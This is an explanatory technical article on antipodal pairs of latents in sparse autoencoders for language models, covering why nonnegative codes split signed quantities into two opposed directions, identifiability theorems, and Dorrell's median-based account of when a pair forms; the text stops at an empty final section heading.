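# Antipodal latent pairs in sparse autoencoders and the signed variables they may represent

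## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is an antipodal pair?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, each multiplied by a strength. In most designs the strength cannot be negative. Some directions in a trained autoencoder form antipodal pairs, meaning that the two directions point almost exactly opposite ways. People who use autoencoders to find out what a language model represents need to know whether such a pair represents a single quantity that the autoencoder has split into two directions, or two separate things that happen to lie on one line.

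### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called its activations. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, the list has 2,048 entries. One can treat it as a vector x, an arrow in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

Autoencoders often take their input from the residual stream. This is a running vector, one per token, that passes through the whole model. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

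x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + output of the layer

This picture comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer adds along a direction remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

Why look for directions at all, and not simply read the 2,048 numbers one by one? The usual answer is the superposition hypothesis, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give as the motivation for the method. On this hypothesis a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have entries. Each concept has its own fixed direction, the directions overlap somewhat, and the overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present at any one token. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025),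 in *AbsTopK*, write the idea as a sum:

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + remainder

Here each h is the direction of a concept, such as gender or sentiment, and each α is the amount of that concept present at this token. Most of the α are zero, and the hypothesis does not require the others to be positive. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a sentence about a monarch, whether the amount of one direction is positive or negative can decide between "king" and "queen". A signed variable is a quantity like this, which moves both ways from a resting value along one direction of activation space.

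To compare two directions u and v, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two arrows equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposite. For instance, the vectors (3, 4) and (−4, −3) have a dot product of −24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is −24/25, or −0.96. A value like that could easily arise by chance in two dimensions. But in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically only about 0.02 away from zero, so two directions in a language model with a cosine of −0.96 need an explanation.

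### The autoencoder in formulas

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write the autoencoder in the standard form, one line for the encoder and one for the decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix of learned weights W_enc and adds a learned offset b_enc. This gives one number, called a pre-activation, for each unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. The activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, producing the code f(x). The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix, W_dec, and adds an offset b_dec to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x.

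A latent is one unit of the hidden layer. It has two directions. Its encoder direction is a row of W_enc, and the autoencoder detects the latent by taking the dot product of that row with x. Its decoder direction is a column of W_dec, the arrow that the latent adds to the reconstruction whenever it is active. If dᵢ stands for the decoder direction of latent i and fᵢ for its activation, the second formula becomes

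x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

which has the same shape as the sum of concepts above. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. It is much larger than the number of entries in x: Sun and colleagues work mainly with autoencoders of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4. The encoder and decoder directions of a latent tend to be similar, but in the standard design nothing forces them to coincide.

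Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty on the code, weighted by λ. Early language-model autoencoders used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations in the code. With this penalty alone, training could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, designers hold every decoder direction to length 1 or weight each activation by the length of its direction.

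Two measures describe sparsity. L0, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it, is the average number of latents active on an input. A latent's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. The mean density over all latents equals L0 divided by the number of latents, so an autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64 has a mean density of about 0.2%. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens, which is about fifty times the mean in this example. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that dense latents made up less than 0.06% of the total in autoencoders with about 131,000 latents.

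### Activation functions that allow no negative values

The main designs differ in σ.

- ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero and lets every positive one through, however small, which according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leads to false positives.
- JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* brought to language-model autoencoders, gives each latent a positive threshold θ, sets anything below θ to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged.
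- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so that it fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty term.
- A Gated autoencoder splits the job between two calculations, one that decides whether a latent is on and another, ending in a ReLU, that decides how strongly. When the two share their weights up to a scale factor, the Gated encoder is mathematically the same as a JumpReLU encoder.

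If three latents have pre-activations of 4, 0.3 and −5, ReLU returns 4, 0.3 and 0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 and TopK with k = 1 both return 4, 0 and 0. All three functions discard the −5, even though it has the largest magnitude and means that x lies far out on the side opposite to that latent's encoder direction.

All four designs produce a nonnegative code, meaning one without negative entries. With TopK, the k largest values could include a negative number, but in practice k is small and the dictionary is huge, so they are almost always positive. Gao and colleagues also add a ReLU in their implementation, which sets any negative values to zero.

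Zhu and colleagues show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each exactly solve a small optimisation problem, which is to find the code closest to the pre-activations, subject to a penalty or limit on active latents and the condition that no entry is negative. The penalty or limit differs between the functions, but all three share the nonnegativity condition, which a designer could leave out. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, likewise calls nonnegativity a common but non-essential choice, one that expresses the idea that a component should contribute in one direction only. That idea suits a concept that is either absent or present to some degree, like a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it suits a signed variable badly.

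### The antipodal pair

An antipodal pair is two latents whose encoder directions are nearly opposite and whose decoder directions are too. Sun and colleagues interpret such a pair as two dictionary entries that the autoencoder uses to represent a single line. The term appeared earlier in the title of a workshop paper by Stolfo and two co-authors, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*.

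*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that runs from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high". Suppose that a model represents this quantity along a unit vector d. Let t be the amount by which the pressure exceeds its resting value, so that t is negative when the pressure is too low, and let x = b_dec + t d. One latent, "high", has d as both its encoder and its decoder direction, and the other, "low", has −d for both. If the encoder offsets cancel the resting part of x, the pre-activations are t and −t, respectively. With ReLU, the autoencoder then behaves as follows.

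| Pressure (t) | Activation of "high" | Activation of "low" | Added to b_dec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (above resting value) | 3 | 0 | 3d |
| 0 (at resting value) | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| −2 (below resting value) | 0 | 2 | 2 × (−d) = −2d |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, and the two latents are never active together. Someone who looked only at "high" would see half of the quantity's range and could not tell a normal pressure from one that is far too low.

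In trained autoencoders, the cosines do not reach −1, and a JumpReLU threshold leaves a range around the resting value in which neither latent is active.

The definition requires the two latents to have opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder because either condition alone can be misleading. Two latents with opposite decoder directions but unrelated encoder directions would respond to different things in x. They could well be active on the same token and partly cancel each other in the reconstruction, which two halves of one quantity would not do. The antipodality score, the usual measure of pairing, therefore multiplies the cosine between the encoder directions by the cosine between the decoder directions.

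### What a pair can be mistaken for

A high score does not by itself prove that two latents are opposed, because near-duplicates also score high. The score is the product of the encoder cosine and the decoder cosine, so two latents that point the same way, with cosines of 0.95 each, score 0.90, the same as two opposed latents with cosines of −0.95. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at the cosines separately. In the autoencoder they examined, the score came close to 1 only where both cosines were close to −1. One would expect this, since a second copy of a latent would take up a place in the dictionary without improving the reconstruction.

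Two latents with opposite labels are not necessarily an antipodal pair. A person or a language model usually writes a latent's label after reading passages on which it is active, so the labels don't determine the angle between two latents. Latents labeled "happy" and "sad" may be at any angle to each other, including a right angle. Antipodal latents can also respond to things that are not opposites. Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are an antipodal pair, but in one text that Sun and colleagues show, one seems to follow facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, they seem to follow healthcare and a press conference. The pressure example is useful for learning the geometry, but real pairs often don't have such neatly opposed labels.

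Antipodal pairs are hardest to distinguish from packing, in which a network places two unrelated meanings at opposite ends of one direction because they rarely occur together. Packing is known from toy models. It occurs in the network, but it can produce an antipodal pair in the autoencoder's dictionary. If a model stored "legal contract" along d and "birdsong" along −d, an autoencoder could learn one latent for each, with opposed encoders and opposed decoders. These latents would meet the definition of an antipodal pair above, even though no quantity has contracts at one end and birdsong at the other. The same problem arises in autoencoders whose latents can go negative. Wieciech and colleagues count the latents in such autoencoders that make real use of both signs, and they caution that unrelated meanings packed onto one direction can inflate the count.

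Researchers can measure how common antipodal pairs are in trained dictionaries and which latents form them, but the results depend on how close to opposite two directions must be to count as antipodal.

The other question is whether a pair shows that the network itself has one signed variable. Dorrell poses the general form of this problem: when an autoencoder behaves strangely, the cause may lie in the network or in the autoencoder. The autoencoder is a plausible cause because autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn substantially different dictionaries from the same data, as Wieciech and colleagues point out. A dictionary is therefore not a direct readout of the model. The angles can't settle the question either, because the pressure gauge example and the example of contracts and birdsong would both produce the same two opposed directions.

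## Why does a nonnegative code settle the sign but need two latents for a two-sided quantity?

The two opposed latents in the pressure example result from the rule that no entry of the code may be negative. To see what the rule does, it helps to start without it. Write D for the matrix of decoder directions and z for the code, and leave the decoder offset out for the moment:

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

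Wieciech and colleagues point out that in classical sparse coding, the older method that sparse autoencoders adapt, the entries of z can be positive or negative.

### The sign that a free code leaves open

If the code can be negative, the data do not determine which way a direction points. Reversing both d₁ and z₁ leaves the sum unchanged, because (−z₁)(−d₁) = z₁d₁. This sign-flip ambiguity applies to each of the n directions independently, so any dictionary is one of 2ⁿ that reconstruct every x equally well, with equally sparse codes.

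One can also reorder the directions, or trade the length of a direction against its coefficient. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, express all of these freedoms in one identity. If P is a matrix that reorders the entries of a code and S is a diagonal matrix of nonzero scale factors, then

Dz = (D S⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P S z)

A reversal is a scale factor of −1. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the only possible scale factors are 1 and −1, which leaves 2ⁿ choices of sign and n! orders for n latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define two training runs as agreeing if their dictionaries and codes match after some reordering and any number of reversals.

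Now suppose z ≥ 0. If a latent has an activation of 2 on some token, reversing its direction d would require an activation of −2, which isn't allowed. So every latent that is active on at least one token has a definite sign. (A latent that is never active contributes nothing, so its direction could be anything.) The definite sign makes latents easier to read, since a higher activation always means more of d.

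### One nonnegative latent covers a ray

However, a nonnegative latent covers only a ray, which is half the line a signed latent covers. As its activation z rises from 0, the vector z·d moves out from the origin along d and never reaches the other side.

Suppose a quantity appears in x as a·d, where d has length 1, and a is 2 on one token and −3 on another. A signed latent along d can reconstruct both, with activations of 2 and −3. A nonnegative latent along d reconstructs 2d exactly, but its best activation for −3d is 0, which leaves a squared error of 9. A nonnegative latent along −d reconstructs −3d exactly, but its best activation for 2d is 0, which leaves a squared error of 4. No other direction u can reconstruct both, because activations z and z′ with z·u = 2d and z′·u = −3d would need opposite signs.

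Two latents are enough because every number is its positive part minus its negative part:

a = max(a, 0) − max(−a, 0)

a·d = max(a, 0)·d + max(−a, 0)·(−d)

The two parts are the activations of the latents along d and −d, like "high" and "low" in the pressure example. The joint code is (2, 0) when a = 2 and (0, 3) when a = −3.

A dictionary contains thousands of other latents, and some of them together might replace −d. Mathematicians have studied this problem as semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of data by a dictionary of any sign multiplied by nonnegative codes, without an encoder or a sparsity penalty. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) first applies the split above to k directions, which doubles the dictionary from k to 2k, and then shows that k + 1 directions suffice. The extra direction is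 minus the sum of the others.

Suppose two signed quantities have amounts 2 and −3 along d₁ and d₂. A dictionary of two pairs, in the order d₁, −d₁, d₂, −d₂, has the code (2, 0, 0, 3). The smaller dictionary contains d₁, d₂ and −(d₁ + d₂), and its code is (5, 0, 3), since 5d₁ − 3(d₁ + d₂) = 2d₁ − 3d₂. It uses fewer directions but can activate more latents. If the first quantity is zero and the second is still −3, the pairs need one active latent, but the smaller dictionary has the code (3, 0, 3), in which the d₁ latent is active although its quantity is absent. With k quantities, this kind of dictionary would activate k latents for a single negative amount, which makes it poorly suited to an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents, of which only a few dozen should be active on any token.

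For a single quantity (k = 1), k + 1 and 2k both equal 2, so the two constructions agree. Gillis and Kumar also prove that the extra direction is unnecessary only when all the nonzero data lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. On a line, this means *a* never changes sign.

### Shifting the offset instead

Zhu and colleagues argue that a standard autoencoder has to give such a quantity two opposed directions. That is true only as long as the decoder offset stays at the quantity's resting value. If the offset b can move along the line, one latent is enough. Put b at −3d, the lowest point in the example, and let the latent measure the distance from there:

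x = −3d + (a + 3)·d

The activation is now a + 3, which is never negative. The table compares this with the other options.

| Amount a | Signed latent, b = 0 | One nonnegative latent, b = 0 | Pair, b = 0 | One nonnegative latent, b = −3d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | 5 |
| 0 (at rest) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 3 |
| −3 | −3 | 0, squared error 9 | (0, 3) | 0 |

The drawback, shown in the middle row, is that the shifted latent has an activation of 3 when the quantity is at rest. It is therefore active on every token except those at the bottom of the range. If the quantity is at rest on most tokens, the latent would take up one of the k places in a TopK autoencoder nearly all the time. An activation of 3 would also mislead a reader who assumes that an active latent marks the presence of something. Finally, the shift works only down to the chosen minimum, so a later token with a = −4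 would get an activation of 0 and a squared error of 1.

A movable offset also brings back the sign-flip ambiguity. If b is placed at 2d, the top of the range, and the latent measures downward along −d, the activations are 0 for a = 2, 2 at rest and 5 for a = −3, all nonnegative. So nonnegativity fixes the sign of a latent only for a given offset. When the offset is free, the sparsity penalty has to determine the sign, which it does easily for a one-sided concept. A latent for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge is inactive on nearly all tokens, whereas its reversed and shifted version would be active on nearly all of them.

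*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) analyzes a network that can represent a signed source only by shifting it. The encoder and decoder are linear with offsets, and the hidden activity must be nonnegative, but there is no ReLU. Without one, no unit can compute max(a, 0), because that function has a kink at 0. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which the best such network recovers each source up to a constant shift. By convention, it orients each source so that, after the mean is subtracted, the lowest value is no further from zero than the highest. This orientation needs the smaller shift.

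Whether training prefers a pair or a shifted latent depends on how the quantity is distributed over tokens.

### What a pair still leaves open

The activations of a pair, z₊ along d and z₋ along −d, matter to the reconstruction only through their difference, z₊ − z₋ = a. All nonnegative solutions have the form

z₊ = max(a, 0) + c, z₋ = max(−a, 0) + c, with c ≥ 0

For a = 2, the codes (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2) all reconstruct 2d, because adding the same amount c to both activations adds c·d and c·(−d), which cancel. The amount c could vary from token to token. Sparsity removes this freedom. The two activations sum to |a| + 2c, so the L1 penalty is lowest at c = 0. The number of active latents is also lowest at c = 0, because any c above 0 makes both latents active. Dorrell uses similar reasoning for single latents, noting that shifting down any latent that is never at zero can improve a code.

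With c = 0, at most one latent of the pair is active on any token, and their activations sum to |a|, so the L1 penalty is the same as for a signed latent. The pair uses two dictionary entries, where a signed latent would use one.

The two latents can meet at different points. If the offset moves from 0 to d, the codes become (1, 0) for a = 2 and (0, 4) for a = −3, and the old resting value becomes (0, 1). Reconstruction is still perfect, and the two latents are never active together. Sparsity over the whole dataset determines the meeting point, favoring one where many tokens need little or no activation. The pair's zero therefore need not be neutral in the network's own computation.

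Flipping the sign of the quantity, by replacing d with −d and a with −a, swaps its positive and negative parts. The dictionary still contains the same two directions, and only the numbering of the two latents changes. With n quantities, the 2ⁿ sign choices of a signed dictionary become 2ⁿ ways to swap labels within pairs. These swaps are harmless because the numbering of latents has no meaning.

A signed code, however, puts 2 and −3 in the same position, and so records that they are values of one variable. In a nonnegative code they appear in two positions, connected only by the angle between the latents' directions. The activations alone show that the two latents are never active together, which is also true of many unrelated latents.

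### Do uniqueness theorems cover a dictionary with a pair?

Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which any sufficiently sparse reconstruction of the data must use the directions that generated them. Such a theorem would be good evidence that the directions in a dictionary belong to the network rather than being an accident of training. But an antipodal pair violates an assumption that most of these theorems make, because its two directions are linearly dependent, with d + (−d) = 0.

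Theorems for signed codes express the assumption through the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) reviews two results that require the number of active entries per code, k, to be less than half the spark. In a space of 2,048 dimensions the spark can be as high as 2,049, which permits a k of up to 1,024. One exactly opposite pair reduces the spark to 2, so k would have to be less than 1.

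The theorems allow negative coefficients, which makes the problem look worse than it is for a nonnegative code. Hillar and Sommer's version of the assumption is that two different codes with at most k active entries never produce the same x. With negative coefficients, a pair violates this at k = 1, since a coefficient of 1 on d and a coefficient of −1 on −d give the same vector. A nonnegative code excludes the −1. The pair by itself then violates the assumption only from k = 2, where codes such as (2, 0) and (3, 1) give the same vector, and sparsity already favors (2, 0).

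One might expect theorems designed for nonnegative codes to handle the pair, but they require independent directions as well. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, let the dictionary W have any signs and prove uniqueness, up to order and scale, on two conditions. The codes must be sufficiently scattered, which roughly means that they spread out over most of the nonnegative region, and the columns of W must be linearly independent. The codes of a pair pass the scattering test perfectly, because (2, 0) and (0, 3) lie on the two edges of the region. The directions fail the independence test. The method also breaks down in practice, since it selects the dictionary with the smallest determinant of WᵀW. For a pair this is

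1 × 1 − (−1) × (−1) = 0

A determinant of this kind cannot be negative, so the pair attains the minimum. But the version with codes (3, 1) and (1, 4) also attains it, so the method cannot distinguish between them.

The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues likewise requires the source directions to be linearly independent, so it can apply to the single signed source a·d, but not to d and −d as two sources.

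So the theorems do not apply as they stand. Pairs are one reason. Another is that a dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions cannot have linearly independent columns, even without pairs. Cohen and Gillis list both overcomplete dictionaries and nonnegative coefficients as topics for further research. The theorems of Fu and colleagues and of Hillar and Sommer give only sufficient conditions, so a dictionary that violates them by containing a pair may or may not be the only solution.

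Nelson and colleagues propose a weaker condition that a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can meet. For any two tokens in the data, every linear combination of the directions of the latents active on either token must have the same squared length as its list of coefficients, to within a fraction δ. This condition still excludes antipodal pairs. If one token activates d and another activates −d, the condition must hold when both coefficients are 1. The coefficients then have a squared length of 2, but the directions sum to the zero vector. If the pair's cosine is −0.95 instead, the squared length of the sum is 0.1, which is 5% of the required 2, so δ would have to be at least 0.95. Nelson and colleagues conclude that opposed directions make the relevance of classical theory "unclear at best", and they avoid the problem by letting latents go negative.

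A researcher could also merge each pair after training into one direction with the signed coefficient z₊ − z₋. The merged dictionary no longer contains two opposite columns, and if it meets the remaining conditions, a classical theorem can establish that the line is the right one. The theorem cannot establish that the two halves of the line belong to one quantity, because unrelated features, such as the legal contracts and birdsong in the earlier example, could be merged in the same way.

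### Earlier cases in neuroscience and vision

Splitting a variable into positive and negative parts is a much older idea than sparse autoencoders. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and the retina uses two kinds of cell to encode some two-sided variables. ON cells respond when a spot is brighter than its surroundings, and OFF cells respond when it is darker. In the early 2000s, Patrik Hoyer's work on nonnegative sparse coding used images already divided into ON and OFF channels. Dorrell cites a 2011 model by Karklin and Simoncelli as one of several theories of neural coding in which the optimal solution splits variables in the same way. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the usual explanation is that splitting a variable saves energy by reducing the range each neuron has to cover, but this alone does not explain why the brain leaves other variables unsplit.

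Artificial networks with ReLUs face the same constraint. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its first layer compares small image patches with learned patterns called filters. For each filter, they found the other filter with the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, that filter tended to be close to the exact negative of the original, while among random filters the lowest cosines were only slightly below zero. They suggested that the network learns both versions because a ReLU erases negative responses.

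To test the idea, Shang and colleagues built the split into the activation function. Their concatenated ReLU returns both max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) for each filter, so one filter serves both signs. If the ReLU was the cause, the network should no longer learn opposed filters, and they report that the pairs did disappear. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a network with the new activation and half as many parameters had a test error of 33.7%, compared with 36.3% for the original.

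These pairs were in the network itself, not in a dictionary fitted to it afterwards. They also became weaker in AlexNet's deeper layers, even though those layers use ReLUs too. A ban on negative values produces opposed directions only where there is something to represent on both sides of zero.

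## When is a pair cheaper than a single latent?

A pair and a single shifted latent can both reconstruct a two-sided quantity, so the sparsity penalty has to decide between them. Dorrell calculates the outcome for data on a line, where each token is a single number x. The loss is the average over tokens of

(x − x̂)² + 2λ × (sum of the activations)

Activations cannot be negative, and every decoder direction must have length 1. The factor of 2 only simplifies later formulas. Dorrell leaves out the encoder at first and gives each token the code that minimizes its loss, which is the classical dictionary learning problem.

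### The best code for one token

Hold the offset b fixed and take a token that lies above it by r = x − b. If a latent pointing up has activation z, the loss is (r − z)² + 2λz. This is smallest at z = r − λ, or at z = 0 if r is less than λ. A latent pointing down would only move the reconstruction further away. The same calculation with the directions reversed applies below the offset, so the best activations are

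z₊ = max(x − b − λ, 0)

z₋ = max(b − x − λ, 0)

With b = 0 and λ = 0.5, a token at 3 gets z₊ = 2.5, a token at −2 gets z₋ = 1.5, and a token at 0.3 activates neither latent. The reconstruction is too small in magnitude by exactly λ on every active token, because the L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence.

Both formulas are a ReLU applied to a multiple of x plus a constant, so an ordinary encoder can compute them, with a weight of 1 for the upper latent and −1 for the lower one. The encoder directions are therefore opposite, as the decoder directions are, and the two latents meet the full definition of an antipodal pair. Dorrell notes that in this case the result for ideal codes also applies to standard ReLU autoencoders.

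### Why a third latent never helps

Even in a wide dictionary, using more than two latents for a variable does not reduce the total activation. Dorrell considers a variable with a small cluster of very high values. A direction of length 1 on a line can only be +1 or −1, so a separate latent for the cluster would point the same way as the existing upper latent and would need the same activation to reach the cluster. The total activation is therefore the same however one divides the upper tokens among latents that point up.

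Dorrell's main proof reaches this conclusion using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best point of a problem with inequality constraints. It first solves for the best decoder, which leaves only the codes unknown. The condition for each latent then contains the latent's total activation μ, its decoder weight α, and a list a shared by all latents. The list has one entry per token, equal to the reconstruction error on that token divided by λ. A latent can be active only on tokens where a = μ/α, and on all other tokens μ − αa must not be negative.

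If two latents have decoder weights of the same sign, applying the inequality in both directions shows that their ratios μ/α are equal, so they are active under the same condition and can replace each other. If the signs differ, the inequalities hold automatically. The latents therefore fall into at most two groups, which point in opposite directions. The ratio is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, which matches the error of λ in the thresholded formulas.

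A more general result in the same paper holds in any number of dimensions. If a solution is locally optimal and no token has a reconstruction error longer than λ, then adding another latent can't lower the loss, and the solution is optimal for a dictionary of any width. A pair on a line passes this test, since its error is λ on active tokens and at most λ on the others.

Dorrell also ran gradient descent on ten nonnegative latents with a scalar input. Only two were active at the end, and their activations matched the predicted formulas. The theory does not require the number to be two, because three or four latents could have encoded the input with the same loss. Dorrell has no explanation for why the optimisation found the solution with the fewest active latents.

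### The offset settles at the median

Putting the best activations back into the loss gives the cost of a token as a function of its distance from the offset:

- distance², if the distance is at most λ
- 2λ × distance − λ², if the distance is greater than λ

This is the Huber loss. When λ is small, nearly every token away from the offset falls under the second formula, so the best offset is the point with the smallest average distance to the data, which on a line is the median.

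If b moves up by a small step s, every token below b needs s more activation and every token above it needs s less. This lowers the total activation as long as more tokens lie above b than below it, so the total is lowest when equal numbers of tokens lie on each side.

When the penalty is small, a variable therefore needs one latent for each side of its median that holds data. One latent is enough when more than half of the tokens share the lowest value or more than half share the highest, because the median then equals that value, leaving data on only one side.

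Dorrell obtains the same threshold by starting with one latent and asking when a second would help. Suppose a share q of tokens has the lowest value and a single upward latent is active on the rest. The errors must average zero, because otherwise changing the offset would lower the loss. Each active token has an error of λ, so each token at the bottom must have an error of −λ(1 − q)/q. A downward latent lowers the loss only if this error is larger than λ in size, which requires q to be below one half. At q = 0.7 the size is 0.43λ and one latent is stable, while at q = 0.3 it is 2.33λ and adding a downward latent lowers the loss.

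### Four distributions

The table applies the median rule to four variables. Its last two columns compare the average activation at the optimum with that of a single latent measuring upward from the lowest value.

| Variable | Median | Latents at the optimum | Average activation | Average activation, one latent from the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 30% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0 | one, pointing up, active on 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
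| 1 on 70% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 1 | one, pointing down, active on 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| −2 on 5%, 0 on 90%, 3 on 5% | 0 | two, each active on 5% | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| all values from −1 to 1 equally often | 0 | two, each active on 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

The first variable gets a latent that is active when its concept is present, as one would want, but the second gets one that is active when its concept is absent. For example, if 70% of the tokens in a dataset were English and the model represented English text along one direction, the sparsest latent for that direction would be active on the 30% of tokens that are not English.

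In the third case a pair is still the better choice, even though the variable is at rest on 90% of tokens. A single latent measuring from −2 would have an activation of 2 on every resting token, which makes the loss about eight times as large. Leaving out the lower latent and accepting the error on the tokens at −2 is also worse unless the penalty λ is at least 2. At that point those tokens are within λ of the offset, so the lower latent would never activate.

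This third case is easy to get wrong because Dorrell summarises the rule by saying that a variable needs only one latent if it is at least half sparse, where sparsity means the share of tokens at the variable's *minimum*. By this definition the third variable is only 5% sparse, although most people would call it very sparse. A signed variable whose resting value is in the middle of its range needs a pair even if it takes that value on 99.9% of tokens, as long as its other values include some above it and some below it.

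The summary also says that a variable active more than half the time will be split into a pair. This holds for a graded variable but not for the second variable in the table, which has only two values, so a median at the upper one leaves nothing above it. For a graded example, suppose a quantity is 0 on 30% of tokens and is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 on the rest. Its median is about 0.29, with data on both sides, so it gets two latents that are each active on half of the tokens. Their combined activation averages 0.29, compared with 0.35 for one latent measuring up from 0.

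This quantity is never negative, so the example weakens the inference from a pair to a signed variable. A common one-sided quantity can produce the same two opposed latents. Under an L1 penalty, a pair on a line shows only that some data lie on each side of the median.

The theory also implies that each latent of a pair is active on at most half of the tokens. The error is λ on every token where the upper latent is active and never below −λ on the others. Since the errors average zero, the upper latent's tokens cannot outnumber the rest. The same argument applies to the lower latent. Dorrell points out that the dense latents Sun and colleagues found in autoencoders for Gemma 2, many of them in pairs, are also active on at most 50% of tokens.

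### From two sides to many rays

A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so tokens can lie in far more than two directions from the offset. Suppose a token lies at (3, 4) relative to the offset. Two latents along the axes need a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7 to reach it, but one latent pointing at the token needs only 5. If the dictionary has enough latents, the solution with the least total activation therefore activates one latent on each token, and tokens share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the offset.

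Dorrell shows that the smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has as many latents as the minimum number of rays from the offset needed to cover every token farther than λ from it. For a small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. On a line, there are only two rays from any point, so the result reduces to the median rule.

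The argument builds on *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008), which recasts dictionary learning as a convex problem, meaning one in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Dorrell's version is guaranteed to be convex only when the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N tokens. A thousand tokens would require about 500,000 latents, so the wide limit describes a tendency rather than any dictionary trained in practice.

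To test the prediction, Dorrell trained 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. The geometric median lay at the centre, and only four latents were active, one for each arm. Two signed quantities produce a cross when at most one of them differs from its resting value on any token. The four latents form two antipodal pairs, as the one-dimensional theory would suggest for each quantity separately.

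The picture changes when quantities vary together. Suppose that t takes the values −1, 0 and 1 along a direction d, that s takes the values 0 and 1 along a perpendicular direction e, and that both are zero on most tokens. If all combinations occur, the data away from the offset lie on five rays:

- d and −d, where only t is nonzero
- e, where only s is nonzero
- d + e and −d + e, where both are nonzero

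A sufficiently wide dictionary would use four latents to represent the sign of t. The latents along d and −d are antipodal, but those along d + e and −d + e are at right angles, so a search for opposite directions would miss them. If t varied only when s was present, no data would lie along d or −d, and the dictionary would contain no antipodal pair even though t is a signed variable. If the values are graded, each ratio of t to s defines another ray, so there is no natural limit to how many latents the dictionary could split them into.

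The errors left by the L1 penalty explain why extra latents help here but not on a line. With latents along the two axes, the reconstruction of (3, 4) falls short by λ along each axis, for a total error of 1.41λ. That exceeds λ, so another latent can lower the loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a related proof that an L1 penalty favours adding directions between the basis directions that already cover a subspace, even though they make no new vectors representable.

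A dictionary of ordinary width has room only for the latents that lower the loss most. Suppose that λ is 0.1, that t is −1 on 2.5% of tokens and 1 on another 2.5%, and that s is 1 on 5% of tokens, independently of t. Adding a latent along −d to a dictionary that has d and e lowers the average loss by about 0.02. Adding one along d + e to a dictionary that has d, −d and e lowers it by about 0.00013, roughly 150 times less, because the combination is rare and the existing latents already reconstruct it fairly well. Training should therefore produce the plain pair long before the combinations, and replace the pair with them only in very wide dictionaries or where two quantities often occur together.

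### How far the theory reaches

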